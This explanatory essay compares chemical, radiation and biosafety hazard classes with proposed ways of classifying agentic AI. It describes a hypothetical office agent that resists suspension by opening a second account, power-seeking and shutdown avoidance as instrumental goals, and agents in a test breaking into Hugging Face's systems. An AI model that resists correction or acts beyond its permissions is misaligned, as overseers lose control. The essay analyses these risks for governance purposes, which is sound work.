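# Why hazard classes for chemicals and radiation do not carry over to agentic AI systems

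## How chemicals and radioactive sources are classified

Hazard classification sorts dangerous things into a small number of groups by how much harm they could do. The best-known schemes cover chemicals and radioactive material. They let a warehouse worker in one country and a fire crew in another read the same few symbols on a drum and know roughly what is inside. Laboratories that handle germs use a related scheme of biosafety levels. Now that AI systems send emails, run software and spend money on people's behalf, researchers and governments have proposed classifying them too, and some of the proposals borrow openly from the older schemes. Whether this works depends on what made the older schemes work, which is easiest to see in their rules.

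### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard, in the chemical sense, is a potential to cause harm that belongs to the substance itself: its capacity to poison, burn, explode or corrode. (Safety engineers use the word for something else, a dangerous state of a whole system.) Exposure is how much contact people or things have with the hazard. Risk is how likely harm is, and how bad it would be, given the hazard and the exposure. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), the rulebook behind chemical labels in many countries, ties the three together in one line:

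hazard × exposure = risk

This formula shows that reducing either the hazard or the exposure lowers the risk. Nobody computes anything with it, since hazard has no single unit. A bottle of cyanide is as hazardous in a locked cabinet as on a kitchen table, but the risk is greater on the table because people are more likely to be exposed to it.

The GHS classifies chemicals by hazard alone because a manufacturer knows what its product contains but not who will buy it, where they will store it or who could be exposed if it leaks. There are also far too many chemicals for any authority to regulate one by one. The manufacturer therefore tells buyers about the hazard, and the buyers, who know the building and the work, arrange the protection.

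The same division of labour applies to medicines. A prescription sets the patient's dose, a drug regulator has already judged the risk of that dose acceptable, and the leaflet in the box describes the risk of taking the medicine as prescribed. The GHS does not cover the leaflet, but it does cover the same compound in the factory, where a worker might be exposed to any amount.

### The Globally Harmonized System

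Before the GHS, a chemical could be classed as flammable in one country but not in another, and exporters needed large staffs of experts to keep up with the labels. A UN conference called for a single system in 1992, and a UN committee approved the first version in December 2002 and has revised it about every two years since. The eleventh edition went online on 12 September 2025, according to *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*, a notice from the chemicals consultancy CIRS Group. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) lists the edition's main changes, which concern aerosols, skin sensitization, asphyxiant gases, the wording of precautions and substances that contribute to global warming. Acute toxicity and explosives are not among them, so the tenth edition, published in 2023, should still be a fair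 guide to both.

The system has classes for kinds of hazard, such as flammable liquids or substances that cause cancer. Most classes are divided into categories by degree of hazard, with Category 1 usually the worst. To classify a substance, a company or regulator collects and reviews the data on it, then compares them with the agreed criteria. The classification depends only on the substance's intrinsic properties. Authorities may consider the likelihood of harm later, when they decide what a given product or workplace needs.

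Acute toxicity is the cleanest example. It means serious harm, in practice death, after a single or short exposure. The measure is the acute toxicity estimate, or ATE, which normally comes from the LD50: the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, preferably rats for a substance that people might swallow. The unit is milligrams of substance per kilogram of body weight, so a *low* number means a strong poison. For swallowing, the United Nations set these limits:

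| Category | Oral ATE (mg/kg) | Label wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | above 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | above 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | above 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | above 2,000, up to 5,000 | May be harmful if swallowed |

If people responded as rats do, the Category 1 limit for a 70-kilogram adult would be about a third of a gram, and the upper limit of Category 4 would be 140 grams.

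The limits between toxicity categories are conventions, although toxicity itself is a property of the substance. The Category 1 limits come from the transport sector, which already used them to choose packaging. A country may decline to use the milder categories. European Union law stops at Category 4 and uses the same oral limits as the UN table, according to REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*. The UN's transport rules label nothing with an oral value above 300 mg/kg. However, a country may not move a limit, or keep a mild category while dropping a more severe one. Authorities can therefore regulate different ranges of toxicity and still agree on how toxic a substance is.

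That agreement depends on tests. The GHS uses existing data and does not require new testing. For health hazards, it accepts any method that scientists have validated to international standards, but for physical hazards such as explosiveness, it prescribes particular tests. In both cases, test conditions must be standard so that another laboratory testing the same substance gets the same result.

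For many classes the criteria are partly qualitative, so experts have to interpret the data. Animal studies and human cases sometimes conflict, and good human data then generally take precedence. In the chapters on skin and eye damage, the United Nations warns that a lack of reported incidents is not evidence that a substance is harmless, because nobody knows how many people came into contact with it.

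### Mixtures

Most products are mixtures, and testing every one on animals would be slow, expensive and cruel. The GHS sets an order of preference. If somebody has tested the whole mixture for acute toxicity, that result decides. If not, but close relatives of the mixture have results, the classifier may reason from those (a diluted version of a tested product, for example, or another batch from the same factory). Failing both, the classifier works from the ingredients with this formula:

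100 / ATEmix = Σ (Ci / ATEi)

Here ATEmix is the acute toxicity estimate of the mixture, Ci is the concentration of ingredient *i* in per cent, ATEi is the acute toxicity estimate of that ingredient, and Σ means adding the fractions for all relevant ingredients, normally those that make up at least 1% of the mixture. The calculation leaves out ingredients such as water and sugar, which are not presumed to be acutely toxic.

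The formula can be read as a count of lethal doses. A 100-milligram sample of the mixture contains Ci milligrams of ingredient *i*, and dividing Ci by ATEi gives the share of a lethal dose (per kilogram of body weight) that the ingredient contributes. These shares add up to the total for the mixture.

Suppose a cleaning product contains 10% of an ingredient with an ATE of 50 mg/kg, and the rest is a non-toxic base. Then 100/ATEmix = 10/50 = 0.2, so ATEmix = 500 mg/kg. This puts the product in Category 4, which covers values between 300 and 2,000 mg/kg. The pure ingredient is at the upper limit of Category 2, so dilution changes the hazard statement from "fatal if swallowed" to "harmful if swallowed", and the mixture doesn't have to be tested on animals to establish this. If a second ingredient with an ATE of 200 mg/kg replaces part of the base and makes up 40% of the product, the sum becomes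 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. ATEmix falls to 250 mg/kg, and the product moves to the more severe Category 3.

If more than 10% of the mixture consists of ingredients of unknown toxicity, the classifier subtracts their percentage from the 100 on the left-hand side. With 20% unknown, the estimate for the original cleaning product would be 80/0.2 = 400 mg/kg instead of 500. This adjustment always lowers the estimate, which means the product is treated as more toxic.

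The formula for classifying a mixture assumes that its ingredients do their damage separately. The United Nations defines a mixture as two or more substances "in which they do not react". If the ingredients react during manufacture and yield a new product, the formula no longer applies and somebody must classify that product from scratch. The formula also has no term for synergy, where two ingredients together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The evaluator must instead consider any available information about synergy, and may assume that one ingredient weakens another only if there is sufficient data to show it. The formula is still a good one because chemists know fairly well when it fails.

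### Explosives and their packaging

Explosives are the clearest case in which the chemical system classifies by something other than intrinsic properties. A substance enters the class because it can produce gas so hot, so fast and at such pressure that it damages its surroundings, but its place within the class depends on how it is packed.

Regulators assign explosives to divisions. Division 1.1 is for those that can go off in a mass explosion, almost the whole quantity at once. Division 1.4 is for those that present only a small hazard if they ignite, with effects that stay largely inside the package. The division belongs to the explosive in a particular configuration, which includes its packaging and any article it forms part of, and it can lapse when somebody changes that configuration. The GHS categories follow the divisions. Category 2 is for explosives that have a division, and Category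 1 is for the rest, which gives the odd result that a Category 1 explosive is not necessarily more hazardous than a Category 2 one. It may simply be out of its box. (Taking it out in order to use it does not count, or every blasting crew would have to reclassify its charges each morning.)

An explosive's hazard class applies to the substance and its container together. This is sensible because spacing and strong boxes determine whether one charge sets off the next, and a fire crew needs to know about the load in front of it, not about a gram of the compound in a laboratory. The scheme works because the container travels with the contents and the rules cover what happens when they are separated.

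### Radioactive sources

The counterpart for radiation is *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a safety guide that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2005. It covers mainly sealed sources (pieces of radioactive material in a capsule or housing) used in hospitals, factories and laboratories.

The natural thing to measure is activity, written A: the number of atomic nuclei that decay per second. One decay per second is a becquerel, and a million million becquerels are a terabecquerel (TBq). Activity alone makes a poor ranking, though, because a decay of one kind of atom can do far more damage than a decay of another. The guide therefore divides A by a reference amount, the D value. D is the activity of a given radionuclide (a particular type of radioactive atom) that could cause death or a permanent, disabling injury if the source were out of control. For cobalt-60,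 D is 0.03 TBq, for caesium-137 it is 0.1 TBq, and for tritium, whose radiation is very weak, it is 2,000 TBq. The ratio A/D gives the category:

| Category | A/D | Typical sources | Danger of being close to it, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Machines that sterilize food; teletherapy (beam treatment of cancer) | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Industrial radiography | Could be fatal within hours to days |
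| 3 | 1 to 10 | Some fixed industrial gauges | Could be fatal, though unlikely, within days to weeks |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone densitometers; static eliminators | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | below 0.01, down to the exempt level | X-ray fluorescence devices | No permanent injury |

The line at A/D = 1 follows from the definition of D. The line at 10 marks sources that could threaten life in a fairly short time. The other two lines, at 1,000 and 0.01, are based on operating experience, lessons from accidents and professional judgement. The IAEA advises against splitting the categories further, because that would imply a precision the method does not have.

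When radioactive sources are near one another, the regulator adds their A/D ratios, much as hazardous ingredients in a mixture are summed. A caesium-137 source of 0.06 TBq and a cobalt-60 source of 0.018 TBq each have a ratio of 0.6, which puts each in Category 4. In the same storeroom, their combined ratio is 1.2, which puts them in Category 3.

The D value depends a good deal on assumptions about human behaviour, as well as on the material itself. To calculate it, the agency's experts assumed that somebody carries the bare source in a hand for one hour, or in a pocket for ten hours, or spends days to weeks in a room with it. Separately, they assumed that a fire, an explosion or a person breaks the source up, and that people then inhale the material, swallow it or get it on their skin. They worked out how much radioactivity would cause severe harm in each case and kept the smaller figure.

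Twenty-five gray of radiation (a gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue) kills flesh. For a source carried in a pocket, the limit is that dose at a depth of two centimetres, because doctors can treat dead tissue in a thigh without lasting loss to the patient. For a source held in the hand, the depth is one centimetre, because a hand does not recover as well. The experts left out deliberate poisoning of food, the cost of cleaning up, and cancers that appear years later. A D value therefore depends both on the properties of a material such as caesium and on assumptions about how someone might carry it.

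When the regulator knows what a source is for, its use can affect the category a second time. Radioisotope thermoelectric generators are power supplies that run on the heat of radioactive decay. A typical one with strontium-90 has a ratio of about 740, which would make it Category 2. The IAEA places all such generators in Category 1 because they tend to stand unattended in remote places. It also moves some ytterbium-169 sources for industrial radiography from Category 3, where their ratio would put them, to Category 2 because that practice has had so many accidents. The IAEA acknowledges in its guide that weighing such factors is "necessarily subjective".

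### Goiânia

In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal entered a half-demolished building in Goiânia, Brazil, where a radiotherapy clinic had left behind a treatment machine with its caesium-137 source inside. They took home the part that held the source, and while dismantling it, one of them pierced the capsule. They sold the pieces to a scrapyard owner, who noticed that the powder inside glowed blue in the dark and gave some of it to relatives and friends. Some people rubbed it on their skin, and a six-year-old girl ate with it on her hands. Four people died, including the girl, and the authorities checked more than 100,000 others for contamination.

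The Goiânia source had an activity of about 51 TBq. With a D value of 0.1 TBq, A/D is 51/0.1 = 510, which puts it in Category 2, for sources that could kill somebody who stayed near them for hours or days. Its use in teletherapy puts it in Category 1. Both classifications are retrospective, since the IAEA drew up its first categories only in 2000, and the 2005 guide cites Goiânia as one of the past accidents. Either category would have been a good guide to how much care the machine needed. The IAEA recommends that national registers include every source in the top two categories, and with such a register an inspector might have asked where the machine was.

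The ratio was 510 both when the machine stood in a working clinic and when the source sat on the scrapyard owner's shelf. Only the exposure changed, through a series of understandable steps by people who had no idea what they had. Material hazards usually become disasters this way, so the classifiers' calculations include a source held in a hand, carried in a pocket or leaking from a broken capsule. They did not have to predict what the caesium would do next, because it always decays in the same way.

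### Five conditions for classifying by properties

Property-based classification sorts things by their own measured features, regardless of how or where they are used. Both the chemical and radiation systems rely mainly on such features, though not exclusively. Neither the United Nations nor the IAEA publishes a list of reasons why this works. The five conditions below are an inference from how their rules operate, and another reader might divide them differently.

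1. **The property belongs to the thing and travels with it.** A poison is as toxic in Lima as in Lagos, so a label from the factory stays true at the other end of the voyage. Explosives strain this condition, and the GHS responds by classifying the package along with its contents.

2. **A standard test measures it.** Two competent laboratories with the same substance should reach the same category. Without this, the category would depend on who did the testing, and a company could shop around for a mild result.

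3. **It changes only in known ways.** Caesium-137 loses half its activity about every 30 years. From that one number anyone can work out that the Goiânia source needs nine half-lives, some 270 years, to fall to its D value. Chemicals can change too, by reacting slowly with air, for instance. The GHS treats the quantities as too small to matter, and calls for a new classification when a reaction in manufacture yields a new product.

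4. **A rule covers combinations.** Toxicities combine through the mixture formula and radioactive sources through the sum of their ratios. A classifier who knows the parts can therefore say something about a whole that nobody has tested, and knows which circumstances (a reaction, a synergy) would spoil the answer.

5. **The thing does not react to being tested.** For materials this is so obvious that neither rulebook mentions it. Caesium emits the same radiation whether or not there is a detector in the room, and no solvent has ever behaved better because a technician was watching. It is what allows a laboratory result to stand for what will happen in a warehouse.

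None of these conditions holds perfectly, even for chemicals and radioactive sources. The two rulebooks contain many corrections for this: a substance must be retested if its physical form changes, an explosive must be reclassified if it is taken out of its box, and a generator moves up a category if nobody is guarding it. Failing one condition therefore does not rule out classifying a new kind of thing by its properties. That depends on how badly each condition fails and whether anyone can write a correction that a factory inspector could apply.

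### Terms for AI systems

In Goiânia, people carried out every step between the capsule and the deaths. An AI system that acts on its own can carry out some of the steps itself, so describing it requires a few terms beyond hazard and exposure.

An AI *model* is the trained network without tools, instructions or a place of use, and is the nearest equivalent to the substance in the drum. An *agentic system*, or agent, is a model given tools and instructions so that it can plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision.

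An office agent might read a firm's mail, edit its records and make payments. When a manager tells it to pay the month's bills, it opens the messages, matches each invoice to an order, updates the ledger and sends the money.

*Capability* is what a system can do if it tries. The office agent may well be able to forge an invoice that would fool an accountant, even if it never does. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. Faced with a doubtful bill, the agent might pay it or query it with the manager. An *affordance* is a resource or opening in the surroundings that lets a system act, such as the agent's mailbox, ledger and payment service. A *permission* is an authorization to use an affordance in a given way, such as paying known suppliers up to 500 euros at a time. The firm can raise that limit to 50,000 euros without changing the model.

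## The case for classifying AI by its own properties

The firm that runs the office agent decides how much the agent may spend, but the developer determines how far ahead it can plan and whether it can recognize that an accountant might stop it. Those properties stay with the system wherever it is used. If some of them are dangerous in themselves, a developer could classify an AI system before knowing who will use it, as a chemical manufacturer does with a drum of solvent.

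### Property X

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument using the term "Property X" for whatever would make an advanced AI system dangerous regardless of who operates it and where. Matteucci and colleagues expect Property X to be a cluster of related features, including agentic planning (the ability to form a chain of actions in pursuit of a goal), strategic awareness (an understanding of who has power over events and how to influence them) and instrumental rationality (choosing whichever action is most likely to achieve a goal).

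These traits might be valued in an employee, but they can lead an AI system to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal, so a good enough planner may take them whatever its task. Suppose the office agent's goal is to pay every bill on time. If it plans months ahead and understands the firm, it might work out that the manager sometimes suspends its account, that suspensions make bills late, and that a second account would solve the problem. It would then have a reason to resist suspension, even though nobody told it to. Matteucci and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop in which a system that seeks power becomes more capable and so understands the world better, which helps it seek power.

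The authors consider AI systems dangerous when capability and Property X are both high; Property X alone is not enough. They compare this to electricity generation, which harms the climate only if total output and carbon emissions per unit are both high. A society can cap its output, switch to cleaner sources or capture the carbon. Carbon capture corresponds to solving the alignment problem, which means making a powerful agent reliably do what people intend. The authors prefer to steer developers towards capable systems with little Property X, the equivalent of switching to cleaner sources.

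The formula used for chemicals combines hazard and exposure. The authors add vulnerability, which is how poorly prepared people are to avoid or limit the harm. The office agent's planning ability counts as hazard, the number of accounts it can touch as exposure, and the absence of anyone checking the ledger as vulnerability. The authors concentrate on hazard and deliberately set aside systems with little Property X, even those that could do damage in a bad setting, so a low rating does not mean a system is safe.

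They rated seven systems that were well known at the time:

| System | What it is | Property X | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts the shapes of proteins | None/low | No agency or long-term planning; narrow domain |
| Facial recognition | Identifies people from images | None/low | No agency or strategic planning |
| Tesla's driving software | Steers a car | None/low | Plans only briefly, in a narrow domain |
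| Simulated nematode | An evolved worm in an artificial world | Low | Plans, but with very limited awareness |
| ChatGPT | A chatbot | Low/medium | No agency; may model its users' preferences |
| CICERO | Plays the board game Diplomacy | Medium | Plans strategically in a restricted domain |
| Gato | Plays video games, chats, moves a robot arm | High | Plans, with strategic awareness, across many domains |

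Gato gets the highest rating although it was a small model that could do little harm, which fits the two-axis picture. ChatGPT's rating is more awkward because it was marked down for having no agency. Developers have since given models of that kind tools and long tasks, and an office agent built on one would score higher. The rating therefore applied to the product as people used it in 2023 rather than to the underlying network.

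Matteucci and colleagues admit that Property X has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They believe experts rating the same systems would largely agree, but they offer only their own joint ratings, so this is untested. They would still act, because they think even a vague cluster can guide policy, better measures will probably come, and trying out policies is one way to find out which measures work.

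Regulating a hazard without a standard measure of it can be reasonable. Britain restricted the sale of arsenic in 1851, but toxicologists did not have the LD50 until 1927, and many classes in today's chemical system still depend on expert judgement. However, nobody doubted in 1851 that arsenic killed people, and lawmakers had many deaths as evidence. By contrast, the link between Property X and the worst harms rests mostly on arguments about future systems.

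Testing for Property X would be intrusive and expensive, so the authors would have regulators first identify highly capable systems by signs that are cheaper to check, such as the computing power, data and hardware behind them. Those systems would then be assessed against a rubric, and developers of high-scoring systems would have to run further tests and keep audit logs before continuing. The authors take some encouragement from the IAEA's nuclear inspectors, who cannot check every fuel rod and rely on random samples and remote surveillance.

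### Harm without a customer

Theft is a good reason to classify an AI system before anyone puts it to use, instead of waiting to classify the use. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, calls for protection against both stolen weights and misuse by customers at most of its thresholds. A thief gets the capability without the monitoring or the terms of service, much as the scrap collectors in Goiânia got the caesium without the clinic's controls on its use.

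AI systems can also cause harm during testing, with no customer involved. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company prepared a later model for release, accordingly treats unauthorized actions by the model as a danger during development, with or without a malicious user. Counting testing as a use would do little to help classify the risk, because a test that is harmless with a weak model is risky with a strong one.

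OpenAI's response shows that the surroundings mattered too. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and tightened limits on their internet access. Its engineers judged from the models' abilities which environments needed the most protection, and much of that protection consisted of isolation.

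### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle germs have long tied protective measures to classes. American laboratories generally follow an advisory manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, on which many agencies base their rules. It defines four biosafety levels, each specifying working practices, equipment and building design. At level 1, people work at an open bench and wash their hands. At level 4, they wear suits with their own air supply or use sealed cabinets, in an isolated part of the building.

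Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on this scheme when it published its first policy in September 2023:

| Level | Germs | AI models, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not make healthy adults ill | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate risk; do not normally spread through the air | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine |
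| 3 | Can spread through the air and may kill | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some ability to act on their own |
| 4 | High risk of deadly disease through the air, with no known treatment | Not yet defined |

Biosafety levels, the scheme that Anthropic borrowed, depend mainly on facts about the germ: how easily it infects, how sick it makes people, how it spreads and where it came from. They also depend on the work being done. The same virus can call for a higher level when a laboratory grows large quantities of it than when it tests a blood sample.

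For AI models, the trigger was a test of capability. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's plans for level 3, which date from October 2024 and remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), combine limits on who gets which kind of access, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when somebody finds a way round the filters. To protect the weights, the plans include requiring several people to approve access and using fake weights as bait for intruders.

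The comparison with germs is weakest here. A level 3 laboratory keeps the organism inside and gives the public no access to it, while an AI company at level 3 keeps the weights inside but sells the public use of the model, with filters in between.

### What the developers have changed

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped applying the term "level" to models and kept it for groups of safeguards, with separate "capability thresholds" to determine when a model needs them. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because its most accurate tests kept changing, and instead required a broader argument that a model was well short of the threshold. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define each level before reaching the one below, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

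Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a company that pauses alone might hand the lead to less careful competitors. For future models, it found a specific list of controls for each level "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a leading figure in the rewrite, welcomes the end of some old requirements, arguing that they distorted the company's safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the new method. Its case on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings consists of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

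Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. One concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns novel weapons. A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold by replacing scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without a specialist, one of a few hundred, whom it would have had to recruit in a world with nothing better than 2023 AI. This careful definition measures the model against the labour market of a particular year.

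The other two thresholds depend less on a model's own properties. The one for misaligned systems applies when people rely heavily on AI that can act on its own and has extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could meet it in one organisation and not in another. (Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold".) The threshold for automated research can be met in two ways: models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation. The second describes the pace of research rather than a property of a model. Anthropic concedes that the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

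OpenAI stays closer to the original idea. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, and the second kept only High and Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, the writer grants that the lower two levels triggered little but misses them because a longer scale helped people compare models.

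OpenAI first used the top level on 1 September 2026, for the cybersecurity abilities of its model Astra. A model qualifies if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore delayed parts of Astra's development, added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI, Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access", so they depend heavily on things outside the model.

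OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still uses the High and Critical levels, but OpenAI said in August that it would change the framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate, as well as their capabilities. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

The third large framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is also built on capability levels. Its latest published version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. In an addition that month to an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels", meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Google thus added lower levels a year after OpenAI removed its own.

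Developers still use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI systems, finds them in the policies of twelve developers. Anthropic has abandoned the table for looking up a level's precautions, not the thresholds. That is still a serious loss for anyone hoping for a hazard class, because a warehouse worker can follow a symbol on a drum but cannot assess eight claims about misalignment.

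### Training compute

Lawmakers have settled on a much simpler property, the amount of arithmetic that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, or about six in total. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it takes about 3.6 × 10^25.

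Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and New York's legislators chose the same figure for their RAISE Act. That figure first appeared in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 400-billion-parameter model would exceed the European threshold but not the American ones.

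Training compute is well suited to measurement. The total is a permanent property of the model, developers can calculate it from their own records by adding up successive rounds of training, and a model cannot change it by behaving well in a test. Compute is also somewhat related to danger, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and greater capability increases the potential for harm.

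But the connection is indirect. Compute is like the activity of a radioactive source before anyone has divided it by a D value. The IAEA could work out how much cobalt-60 would kill a person, but nobody has worked out how many operations make a model dangerous. The relation also changes as training methods improve. To explain its threshold for automated research, Anthropic uses the example of a year in which methods become three times as efficient. At that pace, developers could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, well below the European threshold. Compute also does not measure Property X. Gato, with about 1.2 billion parameters, would have needed more than a thousand trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

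For these reasons, Matteucci and colleagues use compute only to decide which systems deserve a closer look, and warn that some research may produce sophisticated systems with little compute. Similarly, OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, but not in its own Preparedness Framework. Using a compute threshold as a filter spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but the threshold is a poor hazard class because two models on the same side of it may have little else in common.

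### Whether germs are a good comparison

David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences between biological and AI risk matter more than the similarities. Germs attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and attract enormous research budgets. AI could do harm through computer networks, courts, markets, power grids and political systems as well as bodies, and few of these have proved robust. Manheim adds that public health has established defences, reporting systems and laboratory standards, while AI had almost none.

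The point about standards is dated, since the laws in Europe and California now require incident reporting. The point about targets still holds and matters directly for classification. An LD50 or a biosafety level can be a single grade because the victim is always roughly the same, a rat or a person. An AI system has no standard victim, so a grade for its effect on a power grid would be little help in predicting its effect on an election.

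Manheim allows that similar strategies can sometimes help once people understand the limits, but he calls the differences "a reminder and a caution against analogizing".

Readers on the forum where he published the essay disputed some of the biology. One objected that germs also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that these hosts are also fairly static and increasingly well understood. Another had found that practical questions in immunology were usually answered with "it depends", often on something nobody knew. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have accepted ways of finding out, however expensive, but that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment is a weak check on later misuse.

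A commenter named Steve objected to the form of the argument, saying that a difference between two things can't be compelling in general, "any more than mathematical operations can be moist or dry". He said that he and Manheim have very similar cardiovascular systems but probably quite different tastes in films. He thought an analogy fails only when its point depends on a way the two things differ. Manheim agreed that this holds for careful reasoners but said most people were not reasoning carefully. He accepted specific comparisons, such as that governments may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating what happens if it escapes control. But he objected to the bare claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. He also offered to add "often" to his title, which Steve considered an improvement.

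Steve's test is more useful for classification. Stolen weights pass it fairly well because, like an escaped germ, they can multiply out of their owner's reach, so it makes sense to decide how strictly to secure them by what the model can do. An agent with a mailbox and a payment service does worse on the test, because a manager can raise the agent's spending limit and germs have no equivalent.

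## The case for classifying AI by its use

Some researchers think the danger of an AI system usually depends on things outside the model, such as the office agent's spending limit. In their view, nobody can say how dangerous a system is before knowing what people will use it for and in what setting. Most of the European Union's AI law follows the same idea.

### The phishing email

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument for this view. At the time, companies were investing heavily in red teaming (attacking a model before release to see how it could go wrong), and lawmakers were looking for an amount of training compute above which models became dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor thought both groups were assuming, usually without saying so, that a model is safe or unsafe in itself.

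Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a document. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person.

There is nothing wrong with the email itself. Colleagues send each other such messages every day, and the harm lies in the attachment or the linked web page. A criminal can ask a model for the email without showing it the attachment, so the model cannot tell the criminal from a project manager. The only way to guarantee that it never helps a phisher is for it to refuse to write emails at all. Better training does not solve this, because the model lacks information rather than judgement. If it guesses,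 it will help some criminals and turn away some honest customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work just as well whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The phisher's request breaks none of the model's rules, so the argument holds even if the model can't be jailbroken, or tricked into breaking them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

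They see the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that never helped bioterrorists would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may even work better than lying. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

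If they are right, a danger class for a model is incomplete without a stated use. They recommend judging *marginal risk*, the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. In earlier work with a larger group, they found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The cybersecurity finding applies to the models of early 2024, and OpenAI's recent decision to put Astra at its top level for cybersecurity is a good reason to repeat the analysis.

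### Where the argument stops

The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are writing mainly about misuse, which they interpret broadly enough to include students who have a model do their homework. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for outputs they consider harmful regardless of use, such as sexual images of children and memorized copyrighted text. They also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented, which makes this another case of missing context.

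They claim less for other kinds of failure, such as accidents, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read). They think their argument applies to many of these, "though less strongly", but don't work it out. They also say that red teaming and alignment are still useful.

Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with several of their points but objected to the blanket claim. O'Keefe thinks it sometimes makes sense to fix a problem in the model, and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and a general rule against either is unhelpful.

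Narayanan and Kapoor had already made exceptions, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mostly over where to look first. Narayanan and Kapoor look outside the model unless there is a reason to look at the model itself, while O'Keefe doesn't favor either starting point.

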